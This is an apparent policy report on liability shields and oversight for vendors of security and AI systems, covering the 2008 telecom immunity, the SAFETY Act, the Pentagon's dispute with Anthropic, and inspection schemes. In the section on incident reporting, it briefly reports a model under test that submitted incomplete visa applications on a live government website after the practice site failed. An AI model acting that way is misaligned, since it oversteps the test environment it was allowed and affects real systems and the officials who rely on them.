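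Suppose the face-search company could spend $2 million on a wider test that would cut the chance of a fault that does $100 million of harm from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The test prevents $4 million of harm on average, so a company liable for all the harm would run it. If the law caps the company's liability at $20 million, the test saves it only $800,000 on average, and it has no financial reason to run the test.

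If the company passes all its costs on, the government pays $2 million less for the system under the cap. That saving comes at the expense of the people harmed, who are left with an average of $4 million in uncompensated losses.

If insurers cannot estimate that 1 per cent, they might ask $6 million to cover an expected loss of $1 million, or refuse altogether, and a cautious company might decide not to bid. Small firms are the most exposed, since they cannot absorb a large loss. But liability also deters them less, because a firm with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, whatever a jury awards. High liability may therefore drive out careful small firms and leave the reckless ones.

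Governments can deal with uninsurable risk without taking away anyone's right to sue. Since 1958, an American law has let the Pentagon and some other agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. Injured people can still sue and collect, and the government pays. The company then has less reason to be careful, but the agency has a strong reason to demand tests.

### The telephone companies

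In December 2005 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring international communications without warrants, with the help of telephone companies. Customers sued AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and others. By October 2007 more than 40 suits were pending, together seeking hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), which recommended immunity.

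The committee feared that without protection companies might refuse lawful requests or insist on going to court first. It also noted that the law already protected a company that had helped under a court order or a proper written certification, but the government treated the question of who had helped as a state secret. A company therefore could not show the judge a valid order, or say that it had never helped. That is a strong argument for some kind of protection, and it applies to any vendor with a secret customer.

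But the committee did not want to give companies blanket protection for future conduct. The government needs telephone companies' help to access people's calls, so the companies can refuse until officials produce the required documents, and the committee wanted them to keep doing so. It therefore limited the special relief to help given between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, and called it a "one-time response". The main supporters of immunity thus accepted that legal risk made suppliers more careful.

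There is some evidence that security suppliers have withdrawn over legal risk. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, a telephone company, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because it doubted that the request was legal. In February 2008, after a temporary surveillance law expired, the Attorney General and the director of national intelligence told Congress that some companies had held back from cooperating and that intelligence had been lost. Officials said soon afterwards that the companies were cooperating again. These are about the best examples, but Qwest refused a request that may well have been unlawful, and the other companies paused only briefly.

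#### How the immunity worked

Congress passed the immunity in July 2008. Under section 802 of the amended surveillance law, a court must dismiss a suit against anyone for assisting an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that at least one of five conditions holds:

- A surveillance court ordered the help.
- Officials certified in writing, under existing statutes, that the company could lawfully help.
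- Officials issued a directive under the surveillance laws.
- The help was part of the President's programme after the 2001 attacks, and a senior official had asked for it in writing, stating that the President had authorised it and that it had been found lawful.
- The company did not help at all.

The judge may reject the certificate only if "substantial evidence" does not support it. If the Attorney General says disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the evidence in private and may not reveal which condition applied.

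The fourth condition resembles the middle position because it protects a company only for what officials asked for in writing. But it is more generous than the *Yearsley* defence, which fails if the government had no lawful power to give the order. Under the fourth condition, officials only had to state in their letter that somebody had found the programme lawful, and no court had to agree. The other conditions are permanent but would do little for the face-search company, which works under an ordinary contract.

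Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a public certificate and a secret one. He stated publicly that at least one condition applied to each claim, and that it might be the one for companies that had not helped. Customers therefore could not tell whether their own company had taken part. The trial judge read the secret file and dismissed the suits in 2009.

Thirty-three of them reached the Ninth Circuit, which upheld the immunity in 2011 in *In re: National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (FindLaw). The customers argued that Attorney General Mukasey was in effect repealing the surveillance laws case by case. The judges replied that the laws had not changed and that Mukasey had only triggered a defence Congress had written. The customers also called Mukasey biased because he had campaigned for the immunity, but the judges answered that he certified facts and did not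 decide the case. When the customers complained that the law closed the courts to them, the judges said that Congress had "simply limited the universe of responsibility to government defendants". A related claim that the immunity was an unconstitutional taking of property failed for lack of jurisdiction, according to FindLaw.

#### What the customers had left

Supporters had made the same point in Congress. "They can still sue the Government," one senator said just before the Senate voted to end debate, according to the Congressional Record (2008). The day before, an opponent had warned that immunity would encourage later governments and companies to break the law and seek forgiveness afterwards (Congressional Record, 8 July). Senators had already rejected two milder proposals. Dianne Feinstein wanted the surveillance court to decide whether the companies had acted in good faith, and Arlen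 Specter wanted the government to replace the companies as defendant in the same suits.

The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity under investigation for links to terrorism, sued the government and eventually lost. In 2004 officials had accidentally given it a top-secret document that may have shown surveillance of the charity or its lawyers. The courts excluded the document, but the charity and two of its lawyers continued with public evidence alone. They won in the trial court, which awarded the lawyers $20,400 each and about $2.5 million in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the award in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, et al v. Barack Obama, et al* (2012), because Congress had allowed damages against the government for misusing information from surveillance, but not for collecting it. The judges admitted that this might seem "anomalous and even unfair". They also observed that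 the plaintiffs had faced "a moving and shrinking target", partly because the 2008 law had stopped them from suing the telephone companies.

AT&T customers tried again in a case that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* traces from 2008 to June 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The trial judge ruled in 2019 that the customers had no admissible evidence that the NSA had monitored them in particular, and that he could not use the secret evidence without endangering national security. An appeals court agreed in 2021.

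The Senate committee held seven hearings on the surveillance and related issues, so there was not strictly an accountability gap, although the committee had to ask repeatedly before it saw the President's authorisations. But no judgment that the surveillance was unlawful survived on appeal, and the customers received nothing. Specter's proposal would have protected the companies just as well and kept a defendant in the case, though the state secrets privilege might still have ended the case.

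### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act, part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, grants companies protection before anything goes wrong, but only after a review. After the 2001 attacks, companies had told Congress that they could not risk selling anti-terrorism products because one failure during an attack could bankrupt them.

A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security for *designation* of a product or service. Officials consider whether the product works, whether the seller faces a very large or unquantifiable liability, and whether the product would probably stay off the market without protection. If they approve, the department sets the amount of insurance the seller must carry, which is also the most the seller can owe for one act of terrorism. The department may not require more insurance than is available on the world market at prices that keep the product affordable. Claims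 must go to a federal court, which cannot award punitive damages.

*Certification* follows a closer review of whether the product performs as intended, meets the seller's own specifications and is safe. It creates a presumption that the government contractor defence applies, even if the customer is private, such as a football stadium. An injured person can defeat the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department. Under *Boyle*, a government officer must have considered the feature that caused the harm, but the Act requires only a general review. A company that never measured an error rate would keep its protection if it told the department nothing false.

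If the department required $50 million of insurance and an attack left 200 people with claims of $1 million each, each would receive at most a quarter of what they were owed. They might receive nothing if the product were certified.

The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including bomb detectors, guard services, cybersecurity software and stadium security plans. Some use AI. ZeroEyes, which looks for guns in camera footage, and Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners for venues and schools, both have designations. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of overstating what its scanners could detect. Its complaint described a student who carried a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner and stabbed another student. Evolv settled and agreed not to make unsupported claims. The department's approval did not prevent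 the disputed marketing, but it also did not stop another agency from acting.

The Act would rarely affect a claim like that of the man an intelligence service wrongly detained, because it covers only claims connected with an act of terrorism. But if the service had run the search in the hours after a bombing, the company could argue that the false match was part of the response and that the cap applied to his claim too.

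#### Las Vegas

On 1 October 2017 a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a music festival, killing 58 people that night and injuring hundreds. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the festival site. Its security contractor at the festival, Contemporary Services Corporation, held a SAFETY Act certification.

In July 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 of the victims, seeking no money, only a ruling that the Act allowed claims against the seller of the certified service and not against MGM. The FBI never found a clear motive for the shooting, but the Act's definition of terrorism does not mention motive. It requires an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States, with weapons or methods intended to cause mass injury or loss. MGM argued that the shooting met this definition, although the secretary of homeland security had not said so.

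No court decided the point, because in October 2019 MGM agreed to a settlement that eventually reached $800 million, of which insurers paid about $751 million. Courts appear never to have applied the Act's cap to an injured person's claim, so its effect on victims can still be judged only from the statute's text. The case shows that private insurers could cover a very large loss from a mass attack, at least for a hotel company.

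It also casts doubt on whether the department takes the supplier-exit test seriously, because Contemporary Services had been supplying staff for public events since the 1960s, long before this protection was available.

### How contractors have behaved

The clearest case of suppliers refusing to sell is the 1976 swine flu vaccine. Insurers would not cover its makers, and the makers would not release it without insurance. Suppliers can therefore withhold a product when they cannot insure against the risk. Congress made the federal government the defendant in place of the companies, so injured people could still sue. The vaccination programme went ahead, and the government later paid injured people tens of millions of dollars.

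No evidence this clear exists for security technology. *Hencely* offers a possible test, because in April 2026 it exposed contractors in war zones to state-law claims over conduct the military had not ordered. Five days after the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) quoted lawyers who represent contractors. David Panzer said that where immunity, insurance or indemnity did not cover the new risk, contractors would "have no choice but to build the cost" into their prices. Alex Sarria called the standard "unworkable", because the military often asks for support without saying how to provide it. Robert Wagman thought the decision "does not change anything". These lawyers' clients would benefit from protection, yet even their predictions concern prices and contract terms, not leaving. No published data appear to show higher bids or fewer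 bidders since the ruling.

Contractors' past behaviour gives little support to the argument that suppliers would leave. They worked in Iraq for six years before *Saleh* gave them broad protection in 2009, although many may have expected it. CACI stayed in the business while it fought the Abu Ghraib suit for 18 years, and its revenue now exceeds $8 billion a year. The $42 million verdict, which the Fourth Circuit upheld in March 2026 and then reversed in August, was about half of one per cent of that.

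Some companies have stopped selling face recognition to police forces, mostly for reasons other than a lack of protection. In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling, and Amazon suspended police use of its software. Microsoft objected to the lack of rules and said it would not sell to American police until a national law regulated the technology. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about limits on use.

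Clearview is the best example of ordinary law removing a supplier. In July 2020 it withdrew from Canada while privacy regulators were investigating it, and the Canadian national police lost the service. The regulators later found that its collection of faces was illegal. The law did what it was written to do, which was to stop companies from collecting people's data without consent, though a government that wanted the tool could call this a loss of capability.

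Insurance data would be good evidence, but there appear to be no public figures on what AI vendors with security customers pay for liability cover or how often insurers refuse them. There is no European comparison yet either, because the high-risk duties have not begun. Once they have, it may be possible to see whether vendors that must test the systems they sell to police charge more than exempt vendors selling to intelligence services, if anyone outside those services can see the prices.

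### Protection in exchange for reports

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 officials from the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, advised US agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies over the next 12 months, and possibly longer. The officials hoped companies would then report critical incidents. They thought the existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information. The article relies on an unnamed official because the meeting was not public. The White House does not appear to have published the advice, so its exact terms, including which companies and incidents qualify, are unknown.

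The task force had taken the opposite position a month earlier. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version failed to load. The task force responded on 9 October that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate delay. Eastland reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, were arguing at the time that existing liability law would work better than new rules. If agencies now ease liability and nobody writes the rules, federal regulators will have little control over these companies for a year and will depend on what the companies choose to tell them.

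The proposal would protect companies based on what they report, not who their customers are, so it is not a national security exemption. According to the published account, it concerns action by federal agencies, so private lawsuits and state law would continue to apply. It seems to be about cyber incidents, and an incorrect facial recognition match would probably not qualify.

Unlike this proposal, neither the 2008 immunity nor the SAFETY Act rewards a company for reporting incidents. Congress made a similar offer in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shielded companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. Like the warning condition in *Boyle*, a reporting scheme does not address dangers a company has not looked for, unless the company also has a duty to test. Agencies could reduce the problem by protecting a company only for faults that it promptly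 reported and fixed.

The task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design the reporting process. The Pentagon buys AI systems from some of the companies that would report to it. A vendor might hesitate to tell a customer about a fault that could lose it the next contract, whatever the regulators had promised.

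## Who supervises a vendor that the regulator cannot reach

When a law exempts security work, the agency that buys a system is often the only body that can make the vendor test it. The agency has power over the vendor because it can withhold payment, demand records or hire another company. Whether it uses that power to protect people outside the contract, such as someone an intelligence service wrongly detains, depends on its own rules and on who enforces them.

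### What the buyer can demand

American civilian agencies have rules of this kind. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI. One covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it, keep people in charge of it and offer a way to appeal. The other memorandum directs agencies to write contracts that secure the rights and information they need, and that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

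Neither memorandum covers national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence activities, military command and weapons. If the face-search company sold its software to a civilian agency for identifying people in public places, the agency would have to test it or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer. If the company sold the same software to the CIA for intelligence work, the memoranda would not apply.

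President Joe Biden's administration tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with a national security memorandum on AI and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It classified using biometrics alone to identify people in real time for military or police action as high-impact, so an agency had to assess and test such a system before using it. Vendors had no direct duty under the framework, but agencies would have needed their help to comply.

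The memorandum's standing has been in doubt since January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the Biden order it was based on and told officials to review the policies made under it. Even in full force, the memorandum would have done little for the detained man, because a president's instructions to agencies do not normally give anyone a right to sue, and the next president can withdraw them.

An agency can still negotiate its own terms, but under the Pentagon's purchasing rules it normally takes commercial software on the vendor's standard licence, which rarely includes training data or test results. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers obtain intellectual property rights in military AI. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the department's strategy as conflicted, and notes that the department was in disagreement with a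 major AI supplier within five months of publishing the guide.

Past contracts give mixed evidence on whether customers supervise well. The army hired CACI's interrogators for Abu Ghraib through an existing information technology contract that the Interior Department administered. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that officials in both departments had not fully carried out their roles and had let CACI do part of the purchasing work that the government normally does itself. At Bagram, the army had given Fluor clear instructions, but it investigated the company only after the bombing.

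An agency also has reasons to overlook a supplier's faults, because exposing them may embarrass the officials who chose the product or deprive them of a tool they rely on. Partly for this reason, Congress created a Pentagon office for operational testing in 1983 that reports separately from the people buying the equipment. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

### Why legislatures and courts see little

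When a regulator cannot reach a vendor, someone has to check the agency that buys from it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why this is difficult. Secrecy already hides national security decisions from the public, and when an agency uses AI to help make them, even the agency may not understand the system's reasoning. Deeks worries that outsiders will then be unable to tell whether officials acted lawfully and competently, or to make them justify what they did.

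Legislatures depend largely on what agencies tell them. In the US, a few committees receive classified briefings, but their members cannot discuss the contents publicly, and few of their staff could examine a machine learning system. A committee might learn that an intelligence service uses face search but not know to ask for its error rates by ethnic group. Courts see even less, because a person who cannot prove that an agency used a system on them may have no case to bring, as the AT&T customers found. Judges also tend to defer to officials on security, and the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

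Using a private vendor makes supervision harder because the government lacks some of the relevant information. A security service that uses a company's face recognition system may know whom it searched for but not which photographs the company used to train the system, and the company may treat that information as a trade secret. An oversight committee that questions only the service could receive honest answers and still miss the cause of a false match.

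Deeks has suggested that Congress could borrow from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. A similar law for the riskiest AI uses would at least identify a responsible official. In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she considered whether technology companies, local governments and foreign allies could restrain secret work when the usual institutions cannot. Companies know their products and can refuse to sell them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested the limits of such a refusal.

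### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The policy for military use was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

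In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry to meet defence needs.

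Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

#### The government's case

The government's main argument is about who answers to the public. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress can ban any military use of AI that it thinks wrong, but nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On this view, a vendor that can forbid something the law allows is making defence policy, and another company with different politics could forbid something else. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) wrote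 that a firm may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a vendor of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

The government also had a practical concern that Anthropic could disable its model or change the model's behaviour in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary now designing the AI incident reporting process, made this argument in the four-page memorandum that justified the designations. In a later court declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to a limit. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Commanders who combined several companies' models would have to know each company's terms, and a dispute about wording could arise at a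 critical moment. Even Lawfare, in an article arguing that the designation exceeded the statute, accepted that Claude raised some worrying questions about vendor reliability from the government's perspective.

#### The company's case

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate contract terms, but objects to being punished for refusing a term. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

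The company gave a different kind of reason for each limit. On autonomous weapons, it said its training and testing showed that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. A supplier understands that sort of danger better than its customer does, and *Boyle* encourages suppliers to report it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This argument has some support, since American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. The law on autonomous weapons is also limited. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

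As for Michael's fear of interference, the court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before operational use. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael cited.

The government and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. The government has the stronger argument about who should decide defence policy, because a limit in one vendor's contract lasts only until the customer finds another vendor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But the government's right to decide policy is not evidence that a supplier who openly refuses a contract term is likely to sabotage its product. Anthropic's warning about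 reliability would have been useful to the Pentagon even if the company had no power to forbid anything.

#### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts because each law has its own route of appeal. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. For a time, military contractors could do ordinary business with Anthropic but could not use its products in the covered military systems, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

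Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, in Anthropic's favour on nearly every claim. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government no longer defended its claim that Anthropic had a way into installed models, and now relied on a lack of trust. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal, and other agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She set aside the designation and the wider bans, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

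The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that this does not require a bad motive. Anthropic might not be able to reach an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions.

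Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The judges did disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that officials were punishing speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to the refusal of a contract term.

As of early December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court does not appear to have answered. Morse expects it to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s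 Case Next?*, 2026). In August Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, a vendor will be a weak check on a national security customer. A company that refused a term could always lose the contract, but now it might also lose subcontracting work for other suppliers of the Pentagon's systems. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) advises companies to consider this risk before they bid. A small face-search company with one or two large government customers would probably accept the term.

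An "any lawful use" term should also affect who is responsible for harm. Under the middle position, if the face-search company has no say in whom the service looks for, it has a strong claim not to be responsible for that choice. A government that insists on making every decision about use has less reason to object when courts and legislators hold it responsible for those decisions.

### Inspectors with security clearances

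The US already sends inspectors into thousands of private companies that do secret work, though governments often argue that outsiders cannot inspect it. The National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, covers contractors that need access to classified information. To join, a company must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor already in the programme. Officials then examine its ownership, including any foreign influence, and clear its senior managers. The company must appoint a security officer, inspect itself every year and report events such as cyber intrusions or suspicious approaches to staff.

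The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, supervises most of these companies, at roughly 12,000 sites. Its staff visit the sites, interview employees, check how the company stores and shares secrets, and rate the results. A company that fails badly can lose its clearance, and with it the ability to win classified work. The two usage limits did not prevent Anthropic from receiving a Top Secret facility clearance from the DCSA after 18 months of vetting.

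The programme shows that inspection is compatible with secrecy, and that companies will accept intrusive visits in return for contracts. But its inspectors check whether a company can keep secrets, not whether its product works or whom its errors harm. The face-search company could earn the highest rating even if no one had measured its false matches.

A laboratory could test the software without learning anything about operations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, has tested face recognition software this way for years. Companies submit their software, and the laboratory runs it on its own photographs without needing to know how it works. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. An intelligence service could have its special version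 tested in the same way on a classified site, using photographs unrelated to any investigation. The testers would need clearances but not access to the service's watchlist. The results might still reveal weaknesses, so the laboratory could report them only to the service and its overseers.

It is easier to give inspectors security clearances than to make them independent. The DCSA is part of the Defense Department, the largest customer of the companies it inspects. For nuclear weapons work, Congress created a separate body in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to examine safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, most of which private contractors run. The board's staff hold clearances and enter the plants, but they cannot fine a contractor or order a change. Instead, the board makes recommendations to the energy secretary, who must accept or reject them, usually in public.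 In 2018 the department issued an order that limited the board's access to information and sites, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right of access.

A board like this for security AI would suit the argument that ministers, not regulators, should decide, because a minister could overrule it, though only by giving a written reason. The board could also inspect the vendor directly. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose inspectors examine how the intelligence agencies use surveillance powers, can already demand documents from telephone companies that have had to assist them. That power probably doesn't cover a software vendor working under an ordinary contract, so Parliament would have to extend it.

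### Police documentation under Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, on confidentiality, also provides for inspectors with security clearance. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of a high-risk system for biometrics, law enforcement or border control, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises. The regulator can see it immediately on request, or obtain a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read it. The article requires regulators to ask only for the data they strictly need, and it keeps sensitive operational data out of exchanges between national authorities and the Commission.

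This procedure does not directly cover the face-search company's sale to the police. Because the company is the provider, it keeps its own documentation and hands it over under the Act's general rules. Those rules protect trade secrets and security interests but do not require the documentation to stay on police premises. Lawmakers evidently considered software that a police force develops itself more sensitive than software it buys.

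Article 78 contains a procedure that addresses the argument for exempting intelligence vendors to protect secrecy. A rule for those vendors could copy that procedure and add that the file, including any part the vendor wrote, must stay with the intelligence service.

Governments would have fair objections. The procedure is untested because the high-risk duties have not begun, and some national regulators may have few cleared staff who understand machine learning. Intelligence services also depend on secrets from foreign partners, who may stop sharing if they think another body can read them. And a regulator enforcing EU law might have no authority to request access. A member state could avoid that last problem by giving the job to its own intelligence oversight body under national law, which Article 2(3) does not prevent.

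### Certification without a regulator

Customers and companies can agree on standards themselves when no legislature acts. Private military companies have tried this for longer than any AI vendor. In September 2008, a year after Blackwater's guards opened fire in Nisour Square, 17 states, including the US, Britain, China and Iraq, agreed on the Montreux Document. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work, and nearly 60 states now support it.

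The Montreux Document restates what international law already requires of states that hire private military companies, states where the companies operate and states where they are based. It adds about 70 good practices, such as looking at a company's past conduct before hiring it, but creates no new law. It also states that a state keeps its own obligations when it hires a contractor.

Private security companies made their own commitments in 2010, when they signed an International Code of Conduct with rules on the use of force, detention and the vetting of staff. The first 58 signatories included Blackwater, by then called Xe Services. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013, when governments, companies and civil society groups set up an association in Geneva to monitor compliance. Fewer than 150 companies joined it at first, presumably because members had to pay fees and accept monitoring,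 whereas signing the code had cost nothing.

Companies can also hire independent auditors to certify them against an American standard from 2012 or an international one from 2015. The scheme has worked best where a buyer insists on it. The Pentagon writes the standards into its contracts for armed security abroad, the State Department has required companies guarding its diplomats to join the association, and Swiss law requires security companies working abroad from Switzerland to follow the code. A company whose customers do not care whether it joins loses little by staying out. The Russian mercenary company Wagner, which human rights investigators accused of killing civilians in several African countries, never joined.

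Another weakness of certification for AI is that auditors mainly examine management, such as whether a company trains its guards, records incidents and investigates complaints. ISO/IEC 42001, a comparable international standard for managing AI published in 2023, also covers how a company is run and not how often its software is wrong. An intelligence service that wanted the software tested would have to specify the test itself, so the customer would again decide what the vendor must meet.

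Unlike the American procurement rules for national security systems, the Geneva association lets people who believe a member company has harmed them file a complaint. The association can investigate and suspend or expel the company. A similar scheme for AI vendors would let the wrongly detained man complain without first persuading a court to hear him, but only if he could find out which company made the software.
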